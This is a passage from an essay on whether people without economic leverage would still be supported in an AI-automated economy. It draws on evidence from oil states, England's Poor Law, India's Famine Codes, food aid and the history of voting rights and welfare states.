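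Evidence on health matters more here than evidence on democracy, because an undemocratic government can still keep its people alive. *Oil, Growth, and Health* (Cotet and Tsui, 2013) found that across about 150 countries, greater oil production went with lower infant mortality and longer lives. But *The resource curse and child mortality, 1961–2011* (Wigley, 2017) found that among 167 countries, those with little petroleum did better at reducing deaths among children under five. Wigley argues, much as Drago and Laine do, that governments with oil have less reason to keep children healthy because they depend less on taxes.

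Both results could be true. Suppose 60 of every 1,000 children die in a poor country, and oil then doubles its income. If the death rate falls to 50, oil has saved lives. But if the rate usually falls to 40 in other countries that double their income, the oil state has made only half the usual improvement. The results could also differ because researchers measure oil wealth differently or include different countries.

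*Oil discoveries and gender inequality* (Grecu and Bataille, 2022) studied giant oil discoveries, whose timing governments can hardly control, in 136 countries from 1951 to 2010. The discoveries led to higher infant mortality and shorter lives, but the harm faded within eight years and did not appear when oil prices were rising. Production starts about two years after a large discovery on land and up to ten years after one at sea, so much of the harm came before most of the money. This is hard to explain if the main problem is that oil makes governments rich enough to ignore their people. The sample leaves out countries that had made giant discoveries between 1935 and 1950, such as Kuwait and Saudi Arabia.

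Oil seems to harm children most where leaders expect to lose power soon. Bellinger and Fails (2021) found this in *When Does Oil Harm Child Mortality?*, which looked only at countries that were not democracies. Such leaders spend the oil money on supporters who can protect them now rather than on clinics and clean water, which benefit everyone but take years to show results.

*Natural resources, child mortality and governance quality in African countries* (Tadadjeu, Njangang and colleagues, 2021) found that income from oil, gas and minerals raised child mortality in 50 African countries between 1996 and 2018, though less where governments were more honest and competent. Income from forests did not have this effect. A small group can control an oil terminal more easily than a forest, which suggests that concentrated income is more dangerous than natural wealth in general. AI income could be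 very concentrated if a few companies owned most of the computing power.

### Six states compared

The table compares three Gulf monarchies with Norway, Botswana (which depends on diamonds) and Equatorial Guinea. The last column gives infant mortality and life expectancy in a country with a roughly similar income per person. The figures are rounded from UN estimates for about 2023.

| Country | Infant deaths per 1,000 births | Life expectancy | Population in 1970 and now | Country of similar income |
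|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 7–8 | Over 80 | 0.75 million, 5 million | Spain: 3 deaths, 84 years |
| Saudi Arabia | 6 | 79 | 6 million, 34 million | Germany: 3 deaths, 81 years |
| Oman | 9 | 80 | 0.7 million, 5 million | Greece: 3 deaths, 82 years |
| Norway | 2 | 83 | 3.9 million, 5.6 million | Switzerland: 3 deaths, 84 years |
| Botswana | About 30 | 69 | 0.6 million, 2.5 million | Colombia: about 10 deaths, 78 years |
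| Equatorial Guinea | About 55 | 64 | 0.3 million, 1.9 million | Colombia: about 10 deaths, 78 years |

Babies in the Gulf states are two to three times as likely to die as babies in European countries with similar incomes, but the risk is still low. Some of the difference comes from inherited disorders, because marriages between cousins are common there. Migrant workers make life expectancy look better, because they account for much of the Gulf's population growth and many go home when they fall ill.

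HIV explains much of Botswana's poor figures. It infected a large share of adults and cut life expectancy by more than ten years. The government used diamond revenue and foreign help to offer free treatment from 2002, and life expectancy recovered.

Equatorial Guinea is the clearest case of neglect. Its infant mortality and life expectancy are close to those of neighbouring Cameroon, although its income per person is several times higher. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare it with Oman because both countries had resource rents of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. If Oman's rate had fallen only by the same proportion as Equatorial Guinea's, it would have been about 66 in 2010.

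Even so, Equatorial Guinea's child mortality more than halved, and its population has grown about sixfold since 1970. In Nigeria, oil income per person rose tenfold between 1965 and 2000. Yet the share of Nigerians living on less than a dollar a day rose from 26 per cent in 1970 to almost 70 per cent in 2000, according to van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*. The country's population still more than doubled over those 30 years. Neglect by oil-rich rulers has killed many children, but it has not made the population die out in any of these countries. Most poor Nigerians and Equatoguineans could still farm, trade or work for someone.

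Some writers on AI exaggerate how badly oil states treat their people. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states that live on oil and says "most of their citizens live in abject poverty", but gives no poverty figures. The statement is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. In 2022 the UN's commission for western Asia estimated that roughly one Saudi citizen in seven and one Omani in ten was poor, measured against national poverty lines far above the World Bank's $3 a day. Life expectancy in both countries is also about 80, which would be very unlikely if most people lived in abject poverty.

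The statement is closer to the truth for Venezuela, where a 2021 survey by local universities put about three-quarters of people in extreme poverty. But by then the country's oil production had collapsed, after years of mismanagement and then American sanctions. Venezuelans became poor as their government lost its oil income, so Venezuela is a weak example of what happens when a state grows too rich to need its people.

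### Why some rulers share the money

Norway had been a stable democracy for more than 60 years when companies found oil there in 1969. It had honest officials, working courts and one of the lowest infant death rates in the world. Norwegians could therefore insist on a share of the money, much of which the state now saves in a sovereign wealth fund. Botswana held its first national election in 1965, two years before prospectors found its first big diamond deposit. The people of Equatorial Guinea had no such protection when large-scale oil production began there in the 1990s. Their first president had killed or driven out a large part of the population, and the nephew who overthrew him in 1979 was firmly in control.

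Oman had almost no modern schools or hospitals and no elected parliament in 1970, so early institutions do not explain why its government later provided schools and clinics. Eibl and Hertog expect rulers with oil to keep most of the money unless they fear for their own survival. Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970, when neighbouring communist South Yemen was arming a rebellion in Oman's south. His government built schools and clinics partly to win people over before the rebels did. President Obiang of Equatorial Guinea faced no comparable movement, and Moroccan soldiers guarded him for years. A ruler who can hire protection from abroad needs less loyalty at home, and armed machines could protect any government that could afford them in the same way.

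How well a state can support its citizens on oil also depends on how many people share it. At $70 a barrel, Kuwait's output of about 2.5 million barrels a day is worth about $43,000 a year, before costs, for each of its roughly 1.5 million citizens. Nigeria produces about 1.5 million barrels a day for some 230 million people, or $167 each a year. Even a perfectly fair government could not support Nigerians on 46 cents a day. Some of what looks like neglect in populous oil states is therefore shortage, and Nigeria can't escape it without an economy in which people work.

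When oil income is large, sharing it costs a ruler relatively little. Kuwait's royal family could become immensely rich and still pay for free hospitals. But a large income isn't enough, since Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar rents per person and treated their citizens very differently. Rulers also need a reason to share. That may be fear, elections or a long time horizon, but it may also be pride or a sense of duty, which cross-country statistics can't easily measure.

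### Workers without citizenship

Foreigners make up about two-thirds of Kuwait's residents and more than two-fifths of Saudi Arabia's and Oman's. They build the roads, clean the houses and staff many of the hospitals. Yet citizens whose government jobs are partly a way of distributing oil money get higher pay, subsidies and the right to stay. This suggests that people's treatment does not depend mainly on the economic value of their labour.

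The Gulf economies need migrants as a group, but employers can usually replace any one of them. Under the kafala sponsorship system, a worker's right to live in the country depends on an employer. Several governments have loosened these rules, but a worker who complains still risks losing their job and visa. In 1990 Yemen's government refused to back the American-led campaign against Iraq. Saudi Arabia responded by withdrawing privileges from Yemeni residents, and around 800,000 of them left.

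Migrants keep coming because many earn far more than they could at home and support their families with the money. The work can also kill them. The Vital Signs Partnership, a group of human rights organisations, estimated in 2022 that as many as 10,000 workers from South and South-East Asia die in the Gulf each year, and that more than half of the deaths have no proper explanation. Some of these people would have died wherever they lived, but their death rate should be very low because most migrants are young and employers generally require a medical examination before they arrive.

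Citizenship can be insecure. About 100,000 people in Kuwait, known as the Bidoon, have no nationality, although many of their families have lived there for generations. The government treats them as illegal residents and limits their access to jobs and public services. Since 2024 it has also revoked the nationality of tens of thousands of other people, many of them women who had acquired it through marriage. Officials say they are correcting fraud and past mistakes. Whatever the motive, people who share an oil income gain financially when the group gets smaller, whereas a state that relies on its citizens' taxes loses revenue when it loses citizens.

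### How far the comparison reaches

Even the richest oil state needs soldiers, police, engineers and officials, and its ruler has to keep enough of them loyal. It also depends on working people in other countries, which buy its oil and sell it food, medicine and machinery. Children in Equatorial Guinea, for example, benefited from vaccines that their government did nothing to develop. If AI did all this work, at home and abroad, rulers could lose their remaining reasons to keep people content, and neglected populations could lose the outside economy that has helped them survive.

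Rentier-state theory also assumes that the money comes from abroad. A government that taxed AI companies at home would still depend on the domestic economy, though perhaps on very few of its own people. It would have to protect data centres, power stations and property rights, none of which would require a healthy population once machines could do the work.

On the other hand, there might be much more to share. The world economy produced about $117 trillion in 2025 at market exchange rates. If it grew tenfold and governments divided just 5 per cent of it equally among 8.2 billion people, each would receive about $7,100 a year. Oman nearly eliminated child deaths with rent per person not far above that amount, though Equatorial Guinea failed to do so with a similar sum.

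Oil states, however, share mainly with their own citizens. Yemen borders Saudi Arabia and is one of the poorest countries in the world, but Yemenis have no claim on Saudi oil. Saudi Arabia has sent them aid and also led a bombing campaign there. Most countries have no leading AI company and little advanced computing power. If AI income is shared the same way, their people will be in the Yemenis' position, and even a generous government at home will have little to give them.

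## Relief systems that reduced famine deaths

Several societies far poorer than a highly automated economy kept most of their destitute people from starving. England taxed property owners to fund poor relief from about 1600, British officials in India drew up rules for famine relief in the 1880s, and independent India and Botswana later survived severe droughts with few deaths. Recipients rarely had much leverage, but those who paid for the relief usually had some reason to keep them alive, such as fear of disease or unrest, a need for harvest workers, or an election to win.

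### England's Old Poor Law

Real wages in England fell by about 60 per cent over the sixteenth century, and Henry VIII closed the monasteries that had provided much of the country's charity. After several bad harvests in a row, Parliament passed laws in 1598 and 1601 that made relief compulsory. The laws required officials called overseers to tax property in each parish, support the old and sick, find apprenticeships for poor children and put able-bodied people to work. The economic historian Boyer reports that parishes were slow to comply but the tax was probably universal by 1700.

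By then relief cost about 1 per cent of national income, enough to support 5 per cent of the population all year. Most recipients were old people, orphans and widows with young children. They had no vote and little labour to sell.

Kelly and Ó Gráda (2010), in *Living Standards and Mortality since the Middle Ages*, tested whether bad harvests killed fewer people as relief spread. They used burial records from several hundred parishes to estimate how much deaths rose after real wages fell, usually because a poor harvest had made food expensive. The table shows the sum of their estimates for the first and second years after wages fell.

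| Period | Rise in deaths after a 10% fall in real wages |
|---|---|
| 1540–1600 | 8% |
| 1601–1650 | 5% |
| 1651–1700 | 1% |
| 1701–1750 | 9% |
| 1751–1800 | 1% |

In the 1620s the government began forcing parishes to collect the tax. By the second half of the century, the link between harvests and deaths had almost vanished, even though real wages were lower than they had been a century before.

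London provides the best evidence that relief mattered. Its labourers earned at least one and a half times as much as those in Oxford, yet until about 1750, deaths in London still rose after real wages fell. The city made no serious effort to organise public relief until the 1720s.

The high figure for 1701–1750 comes mostly from two crises. Kelly and Ó Gráda (2009), in *The Old Poor Law*, estimate about 170,000 excess deaths in 1727–30, or more than 3 per cent of the population, and 80,000 in 1740–42. Food prices rose less in these crises than in earlier years when England had escaped famine. In the first crisis, an epidemic, probably influenza, struck people already weakened by hunger. Parishes could give people money for bread but could do little about an epidemic.

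### Better farming or better relief?

English farming also improved. Davenport (2024) credits drained marshes, better livestock and a national grain market as well as the Poor Law. In the 1690s, cold and wet summers killed perhaps a tenth of the people of France and Scotland, but deaths in England did not rise. One reason is that English farmers grew several kinds of grain, so people who could not afford wheat could eat barley or oats. The poorest needed money even for oats, and Hoyle suggests that some of it came from the poor rate, a tax paid by the farmers.

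Thomas Malthus was usually a fierce critic of the Poor Law, but he saw it work in 1799 and 1800, when bad weather ruined crops across northern Europe. In northern Sweden, grain prices doubled and people ground birch bark to make bread. In England, prices tripled, but nobody starved. Malthus concluded that Poor Law relief had pushed prices up by letting the poor keep buying food, which spread the distress "among five or six million, instead of two or three".

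Suppose ten families normally eat ten sacks of grain each, and the harvest yields only 90 sacks. If the poorest family has no money, the other nine can eat as usual while it starves. If the parish gives that family enough money to compete for grain, the price rises until all ten families eat about nine sacks each. Relief adds no food, but the poorest family survives because the others eat less.

Regional differences suggest that relief was not the only reason famine deaths fell. In the mid-1780s the northernmost counties spent less than two shillings per person on the poor, while several southern counties spent more than eight. Yet Kelly and Ó Gráda found that deaths fluctuated about as much in the south as in the north. Northerners had cheaper milk and fuel, and many had steadier work. Modest relief may have been enough where people had other ways to get through a bad year.

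There is also evidence from when the government cut relief. An 1834 law aimed to stop parishes from supporting able-bodied people at home and make those people enter harsh workhouses instead. Relief spending per person fell by 43 per cent between 1831 and 1841. *The new poor law and the health of the population* (Green, Mesevage and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cuts raised mortality among children aged one to four by 8 to 10 per cent and lowered rural life expectancy by 2 to 4 per cent, or 10 to 20 months for a baby otherwise expected to live 42 years. The paper attributes the harm mainly to the loss of allowances for large families.

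### Why English taxpayers paid

Rich people had a selfish reason to feed the poor, because hungry people spread disease as they travelled in search of work or charity. The rich had enough to eat but could still catch these diseases. Kelly and Ó Gráda found that before the Black Death of 1348–49, nobles also died in greater numbers after bad harvests, usually a year later.

Relief also reduced unrest. In *Social Institutions, Violence, and Innovations*, Greif and Iyigun (2012) compared 39 English counties between 1650 and 1830 and found less unrest where relief was more generous. So people who could not withhold valuable work still had some leverage, because they could riot.

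Farmers who hired labourers had a more direct interest in relief, and by the early nineteenth century they controlled most rural parish councils. They needed many workers at harvest time but few in winter, so they laid workers off and let the parish support them until spring. A farmer who paid a fifth of the parish's taxes could pass four-fifths of that winter cost to shopkeepers and other taxpayers. Boyer argues that this helps to explain why relief was so high from 1795 to 1834, and that relief fell partly because the new law weakened these farmers' control.

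This history supports part of the leverage theory, since relief for able-bodied workers was most generous when powerful employers needed them. The theory doesn't explain the pensions that parishes had paid to elderly widows for two centuries, which probably had more to do with religion, a sense of duty and the law. In an automated economy, several of the selfish motives for relief would weaken or disappear, because owners would not need harvest workers and typhus would not affect their machines.

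### India's Famine Codes

Famines in nineteenth-century India mainly killed farm labourers and artisans, who lost their earnings when drought stopped work in the fields. In 1861 an official named Baird Smith called these disasters "rather famines of work than of food", more than a century before Sen's theory of entitlements.

The government prevented most deaths during a food crisis in Bihar in 1873–74. An official commission later complained that "life was preserved, but money was spent profusely." Officials cut spending harshly in the next famine, from 1876 to 1878, and more than 5 million people died. In 1880 the commission recommended written rules so that officials would no longer have to improvise. Each province then adopted its own version of a model Famine Code.

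Local officials had to watch for signs of distress, such as soaring grain prices, rising theft and people wandering in search of food. Prices alone could mislead them. During a famine in 1860–61, food cost more in Moradabad district than almost anywhere else in the region, but its farming population suffered comparatively little. Officials therefore opened test works, which offered hard labour for low pay. If large numbers of people came, the government was supposed to declare a famine and open public works throughout the area.

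Anyone who came forward could then build roads or dig canals for a subsistence wage. People too old, young or ill to work received free grain, money or cooked food, which officials called gratuitous relief. The government left it to private traders to bring in the food that workers would buy with their wages.

Dreze (1988), in *Famine Prevention in India*, explains why the commission chose hard labour. The government wanted to save money but could not investigate the finances of millions of people, so it looked for conditions that only the desperate would accept. Officials had tried making people travel a long way for relief or live in a poorhouse. Both were dangerous because many people would not leave home until they were very weak, and some died before they would accept help on those terms. Cooked meals deterred people who were not in need but were hard to provide on a huge scale. Labour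 worked better, and officials could adjust the number of applicants by changing the wage.

Relief works produced useful roads and canals, but the work served mainly to show who needed help. A government could therefore run such a scheme even if human labour had no economic value, although a very rich society could afford to feed people without testing their need.

The Codes did not end famine. In 1896–97 and 1899–1900, crops failed across much of India and millions died despite large relief programmes. There were then few famines until 1943. Dreze notes that food production per person was falling over this period, so better harvests cannot explain the improvement. Railways helped by carrying grain to places where prices were high, though traders also exported grain from India during famines. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy partly credits better statistics and scientific knowledge, which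 helped officials predict and respond to famines.

The labourers who depended on the Codes had no vote, and employers could easily replace them. Dreze suggests several possible motives for helping them, including political stability, tax revenue, British public opinion and compassion, but says historians have not established which mattered most.

### Why Bengal's officials did not use the Code

Bengal's Famine Code never came fully into force in 1943 because the government did not declare a famine. The governor said this was because there was too little food for rations, but there was another practical obstacle. The Code relied on merchants to bring in grain once people had money to buy it. With grain trade between provinces blocked and ships scarce, extra wages might have raised the price of rice more than the supply.

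The government probably also had political reasons not to declare a famine. Officials had spent months insisting that Bengal had enough rice, partly to persuade hoarders to sell. A declaration would have contradicted them and committed the government to a huge expense during a war. The people of Bengal could not enforce the duty described in the Code.

### Elections, newspapers and famine

Sen's best-known claim about famine is that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a major one. He argues that rulers themselves never starve, but elections and public criticism give them a political reason to prevent famine. Newspapers also keep the government informed. During China's famine of 1959–61, local officials exaggerated their harvests so much that the leadership believed it had about 100 million more tonnes of grain than it did.

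Famine victims are usually a minority, so their votes alone could seldom bring down a government. Sen thought newspapers and opposition parties could persuade everyone else to care. Prevention is also cheap, because famines rarely threaten more than a tenth of a population, and those people are so poor that replacing their incomes would typically cost no more than about 3 per cent of national income. If AI took away most people's earnings, the victims would have many more votes, but their incomes would also be far more expensive to replace.

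In *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, Besley and Burgess tested part of this reasoning by examining how much Indian states increased food distribution and disaster spending when harvests fell or floods damaged crops between 1958 and 1992. States responded more strongly where newspaper circulation was higher and politicians were more accountable to voters. Comparing Indian states holds national institutions constant, unlike comparing India with China. But states with many newspaper readers may also have had better officials, and the study measures relief provided, not lives saved.

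Sudan is one of the strongest alleged counterexamples. It had an elected government in 1988, when a famine in the south killed perhaps 250,000 people. But many of the victims had no vote, because civil war had prevented voting in much of the south. The deaths also involved a great deal of violence, with militias allied with the government stealing people's cattle and grain. Critics also cite food crises under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, though estimates of the deaths vary widely. Defenders can exclude such cases by saying the democracies were not functioning properly, which makes the claim harder to disprove.

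The eastern Indian state of Bihar fits the theory better. Its harvest failed in 1966, and the ruling party lost power in a state election early the next year. The new state government declared a famine within weeks, which helped bring in food and money. Researchers still disagree about how many people died.

Democracy has done much less to prevent ordinary hunger than to prevent famine. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Dreze and Sen compared India's death rate of 12 per 1,000 people with China's 7. In India's population of 781 million, the difference came to 3.9 million deaths a year. At that rate, India lost as many extra people in about eight years as China had lost in its great famine. In 2019–21, about 36 per cent of Indian children under five were still too short for their age, a sign of long-term undernutrition. Voters can blame a government for a sudden famine, but children who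 die a few at a time from poor diets and dirty water attract less attention. A slow decline in an automated economy might also attract little attention.

### Maharashtra and Botswana

The drought of 1970 to 1973 in the western Indian state of Maharashtra was one of the hardest tests of public relief. In the third year, the state's grain harvest was roughly half its normal size. At the peak, in May 1973, nearly 5 million of the state's 50 million people worked on relief projects. In many of the worst-hit villages, relief wages provided more than half of all income. This income drew in grain from other states, and traders smuggled some of it past official controls.

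People ate less, but the reduction was spread widely instead of falling only on the poorest. Stephen Devereux's list of twentieth-century famines still gives about 130,000 deaths for Maharashtra, roughly 0.3 per cent of its population. In Bengal, about 5 per cent died. Dreze considers Maharashtra one of India's greatest successes in famine relief but warns that it was not typical.

The labourers had some leverage because they could vote and protest. They marched on government offices to demand work and struck over late pay. The state later made employment a legal right for rural adults willing to do manual work, and paid for it partly through a tax on city professionals. Taxpayers in Bombay benefited if fewer hungry people moved there, and landowners gained new roads and irrigation.

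Botswana had similar success with a much smaller population. Drought destroyed most of its grain crop year after year between 1982 and 1987. At the height of the relief programme, more than half of its roughly 1.1 million people received free food. Projects employed about 60,000 to 90,000 people a year, and their wages replaced perhaps a third of the income families lost from failed crops. Child malnutrition rose in the early years and later fell, and there is no sign of mass death.

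The government could afford this because it had diamond revenue and foreign food aid. It also depended on rural voters, so many recipients had political leverage even when their work was worth little. The government could still have won elections without feeding every remote village.

### Food aid from abroad

International food aid is the closest example of a system that supports people with no leverage. A refugee in Chad cannot vote in the donor countries, pays them no taxes and sells them almost nothing. Yet governments and private donors have fed many millions of such people through the United Nations World Food Programme.

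Some of the donors' motives were commercial. The United States began large-scale food aid in 1954 partly to get rid of surplus crops, and for decades it required much of the aid to travel on American ships. Farmers and shipping companies therefore had a reason to lobby for the programme. Donors also used food to win allies, and many of their citizens did not want people to starve.

This support has proved easy to withdraw. The World Food Programme raised almost $10 billion in 2024, nearly half of it from the United States, but its funding fell by about 40 per cent in 2025. Lawrence Wittner, in *World Hunger and Starvation Have Reached a Crisis Level* (2026), accuses the Trump administration of trying to end all American food assistance. Massoud reported in *WFP warns Sudan food aid could be cut within weeks* (September 2026) that 20 million people in Sudan faced acute hunger. The agency has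 also cut food aid in Gaza by about a third, which will leave half a million people without it, according to its *Funding cuts force WFP to drastically reduce lifesaving assistance in Gaza*. In the West Bank it is halving the number of people it helps, although the agency says needs there have more than doubled since 2023.

Wars caused much of this hunger, so any deaths will not result from neglect alone. They will also be hard to count, because few officials register deaths in a war zone and many people who lose rations survive by selling belongings or relying on relatives. The agency estimated in 2025 that funding shortfalls could push 10.5 to 13.7 million more people into emergency levels of hunger, one step below famine. Daniella Cavalcanti, Davide Rasella and colleagues projected that year that cuts to American aid could cause about 14 million extra deaths by 2030. Their figure covers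 cuts to medicine as well as food, and it is very uncertain because they extrapolated from past statistical associations.

Donors could easily afford more. The World Food Programme (2026) plans to help 91 million people in 2027 for just over $12 billion, or about 36 cents per person per day. That total is roughly 0.01 per cent of world income.

The table compares the relief systems, with their motives and failures simplified.

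| Institution | Who paid | Why they paid | How it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Poor Law | Local property owners | Legal duty, religion, fear of disease and unrest, need for farm workers | Epidemics overwhelmed it in the 1720s and 1740s, and Parliament cut it in 1834 |
| Famine Codes | The colonial government, from Indian taxes | Stability, revenue, British opinion, compassion | Millions died in 1896–1900, and officials did not declare a famine in Bengal in 1943 |
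| Maharashtra's relief works | State and national governments | Votes, protests, benefits to landowners | Perhaps 130,000 people still died |
| Botswana's drought relief | The government and foreign donors | Rural votes, public duty, donors' goodwill | Child malnutrition rose in the early years |
| International food aid | Mostly governments of rich countries | Compassion, foreign policy, farming and shipping interests | Donors cut funding while needs were high |

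## Voting rights, welfare states and shared ownership of capital

Rich countries support millions of people who earn nothing, through pensions, benefits and public services that voters can defend at elections. According to one influential account, ordinary people gained these protections because they could strike, riot or refuse to fight. If so, the protections might disappear if strikes no longer disrupted production and machines did the fighting. But institutions can outlast the conditions that created them, and some reforms helped people who had never been able to threaten anyone.

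### Votes as a way to avoid revolution

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that rich elites feared revolution and could not prevent it by promising money, so they gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them. The poor can threaten revolt only now and then, for example in a depression or after a lost war. An elite that pays them to stay quiet can stop paying once the danger has passed, and the poor know this. With the vote, they can set taxes themselves even when they cannot threaten revolt.

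Suppose the poor receive 10 a year without transfers, 15 in a year when the elite pays as much as it can, and 12 a year after a revolution. An elite that keeps power pays only when revolt is possible. If that is true in a fraction q of years, staying loyal gives patient poor people an average of

10 + 5q

If revolt is possible in one year out of ten, loyalty is worth 10.5. That is less than the 12 they would get from a revolution, so the elite has to offer the vote, which is worth 15. If revolt is possible in six years out of ten, loyalty is worth 13, and the elite can keep power by paying. So a well-organised working class may be less likely to win the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state decades before it became a full democracy in 1919.

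The timing of Britain's reforms fits this pattern. Earl Grey, the prime minister who extended the vote to more people in 1832 after years of riots, said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution." The 1867 reform followed riots in London's Hyde Park and raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Taxes then grew from 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 per cent in 1870 to 100 per cent in 1900.

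Elites may also have extended the vote because they preferred the politics it produced. Lizzeri and Persico argue in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage* that politicians with few voters win elections by handing out personal favours, while politicians with many voters have to offer programmes that benefit everyone. Most of the elite could therefore prefer a wider franchise even if the poor posed no threat. This motive would remain even if strikes and riots ended, but only while the rich still used the same water supply and streets as everyone else.

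Fear of revolution is hard to measure, so Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, used revolutions in other countries as a proxy. News of an uprising abroad could encourage discontented people at home and frighten their rulers. Across Europe from 1820 to 1938, each additional revolutionary event elsewhere was associated with a rise of about 2 percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and with 75 per cent higher odds of a suffrage reform. For a country that normally had a 4 per cent chance of reform in a given year, those higher odds would mean a chance of about 7 per cent.

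Countries that were about to reform anyway might have been more exposed to foreign revolutions. Aidt and Jensen calculate that, to explain the whole result, such unmeasured differences would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as all the differences they measured. They consider that highly implausible, but accept that some readers will treat the finding as only a correlation.

Fear does not always produce reform. In Aidt and Jensen's model, an elite facing revolt extends the vote only if

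σ > L / (1 − β),

where σ is the cost of repression, L is what the elite loses each year under democracy, and β is the value it puts on next year's income relative to this year's. If L is 5 and β is 0.95, democracy costs the elite 100 in total. It will extend the vote if repression would cost 120, and send in the troops if repression would cost 30. Surveillance software and armed drones could make repression much cheaper.

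This theory is better at explaining how people gained the vote than at predicting whether they would keep it. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that an elite cannot take the vote back. They acknowledge that coups happen but argue that excluding people is difficult once political parties have formed. If machines ended the threat of revolt for good, then in this model an elite that still held all the power would pay the poor nothing, but an existing democracy would go on taxing the rich. So the theory supports a pessimistic forecast only if something else lets the elite end democracy.

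### Mass armies and taxes on the rich

The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage think that war raised taxes on the rich more than voting rights did. Before 1914, income tax rates on high earners never exceeded 10 per cent, Scheve said in Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*. In countries that mobilised mass armies for the First World War, top rates rose above 70 per cent, and in the Second World War some rose above 90 per cent.

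The countries most desperate for money were not the ones that taxed the rich most. Scheve and Stasavage attribute the increases to a belief that if the state conscripted ordinary men to fight, it was only fair that the wealthy sacrifice something too. They found surprisingly little evidence that becoming democratic or very unequal leads countries to tax the rich, although democracies responded more strongly to mass mobilisation than other states did.

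*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) examined 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000 and found that mass armies depended on technology. Railways allowed states to move and supply far larger armies, and precision weapons later made such armies less useful. Scheve expects drones and professional soldiers to fight future wars, so he doesn't expect top tax rates to return to their post-war levels.

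The decline of mass armies is a partial test of what happens when people lose a source of leverage. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and most of western Europe did so after the Cold War. Top tax rates fell, as Scheve and Stasavage would expect. But average public social spending in rich countries rose from about 15 per cent of national income in 1980 to about 21 per cent in 2024. Welfare states survived the loss of one kind of leverage, but most people still had jobs and votes.

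### Voters who pay themselves

Lindert (2004) concludes in *Findings*, a chapter from a history of social spending, that governments spent so little on the poor before the twentieth century mainly because so few people had a political voice. Charity did not fill the gap, as Lindert (2013) finds in *Private Welfare and the Welfare State* that private giving has never been a large share of the economy and that donors tend to favour people like themselves. In the twentieth century, the world wars and the Great Depression persuaded many people that they might need help too.

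Lindert's account of public spending on old people counts against the view that states invest only in people who will be productive. Since the 1960s, poverty has fallen much more among the old than among children, although money spent on children does more for economic growth. The bias toward the old is strongest in Japan, the United States, Italy and Greece. Lindert attributes it to "gray power", meaning that old people are numerous and vote at high rates. They won this spending by voting, without threatening to stop work.

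Extending the vote does not automatically raise government spending. In *Democratization and the Size of Government*, Aidt found that western European governments between 1820 and 1913 spent more per person where more people could vote. But tax revenue fell at first and later rose, and the pattern may not be causal.

If AI took away most people's earnings, a large majority of voters would depend on the state, which would strengthen the pressure Duvenaud described to shut them out.

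### Reforms for people who posed little threat

Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and abolished slavery in most of its colonies from 1834, although sugar was still profitable. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain nearly 2 per cent of its national income each year for 60 years. Enslaved people had no vote and could not withhold their labour without severe punishment. Most of the pressure on Parliament came from religious campaigners and from hundreds of thousands of people who signed petitions.

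Enslaved people still had some leverage. Those in Haiti had defeated France by 1804, and tens of thousands in Jamaica rebelled shortly before Parliament voted for abolition. The 1832 reform had also removed some of the parliamentary seats that slave owners controlled.

Children are a clearer case, because they could threaten almost nobody. In 1833 Parliament barred most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited the hours of older ones. Many adult workers hoped that a shorter day for children would mean a shorter day for everyone, since mills could not easily run without children. The economic historian Clark Nardinelli argues that rising incomes and better machinery were already reducing child labour. Concern for the children mattered, but it succeeded alongside other interests.

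Acemoglu and Robinson attribute votes for women mostly to changed values, because suffragettes organised disruption but never seriously threatened revolution. They add that giving women the vote moved little money from rich to poor, so elites had less to lose.

These examples disprove the claim that people without leverage never gain anything, but they are weaker evidence that such people would receive an income for life. Abolition required slave owners to stop enslaving people, and Parliament compensated the owners but gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. Child labour laws cost the state only the wages of a few inspectors.

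Foreign aid comes closer to what people without earnings would need. In 2024 rich countries gave about 0.3 per cent of their national income in official aid. If the world economy were ten times today's size and the same share of it were divided equally among everyone on Earth, each person would receive about $1.33 a day, less than half of the World Bank's $3 poverty line. Reaching $3 would require an economy about 23 times today's size. Today's level of generosity could therefore keep people alive in a rich enough world, provided food did not become more expensive.

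### Would elites undo the reforms?

Carvalho draws on Acemoglu and Robinson's theory to describe an unlikely worst case in which elites need neither workers nor soldiers. Those elites may choose to unwind public education, health care, pensions and unemployment insurance, and they would have no incentive to support a basic income.

Carvalho doubts that moral commitment would save these programmes. A feudal lord could be brutal, but he lived among stewards, cooks and blacksmiths and owed them traditional obligations. An owner who lives among robots might rarely meet other people. Lindert's work gives this some support, since voters tend to resent paying for people they see as different. But the pattern has large exceptions. Belgium has a generous welfare state despite bitter division between its French and Flemish speakers, while South Korea is ethnically homogeneous and spends little public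 money on the poor.

Owners might also put their wealth beyond the reach of taxes. In Carvalho's example, a family with a car factory sells cars and pays tax on its profits, wages and purchases. If it converts the factory to make robots that cook, clean and grow food on its own land, there are no sales left to tax. Acemoglu and Robinson's model contains a similar limit. The highest tax rate that a democracy can collect is

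(A − B) / A,

where A is what capital produces in the taxed market and B is what it produces at home, untaxed. If A is 10 and B is 4, voters can take 60 per cent. If robots raise B to 9, they can take only 10 per cent. Democracy could survive and still have less to share out. Governments could respond by taxing land, power stations and computer chips, which are harder to hide than household work.

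Even if owners had no reason to keep a welfare programme, they might not have a strong reason to abolish it. If food stayed cheap, owners in a much larger economy would gain little by ending support for everyone else, and someone would have to push the change through parliaments and courts against most of the electorate. Undoing the reforms would become much easier if a small group controlled the armed machines. Carvalho cites research showing that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, which helped suppress further unrest.

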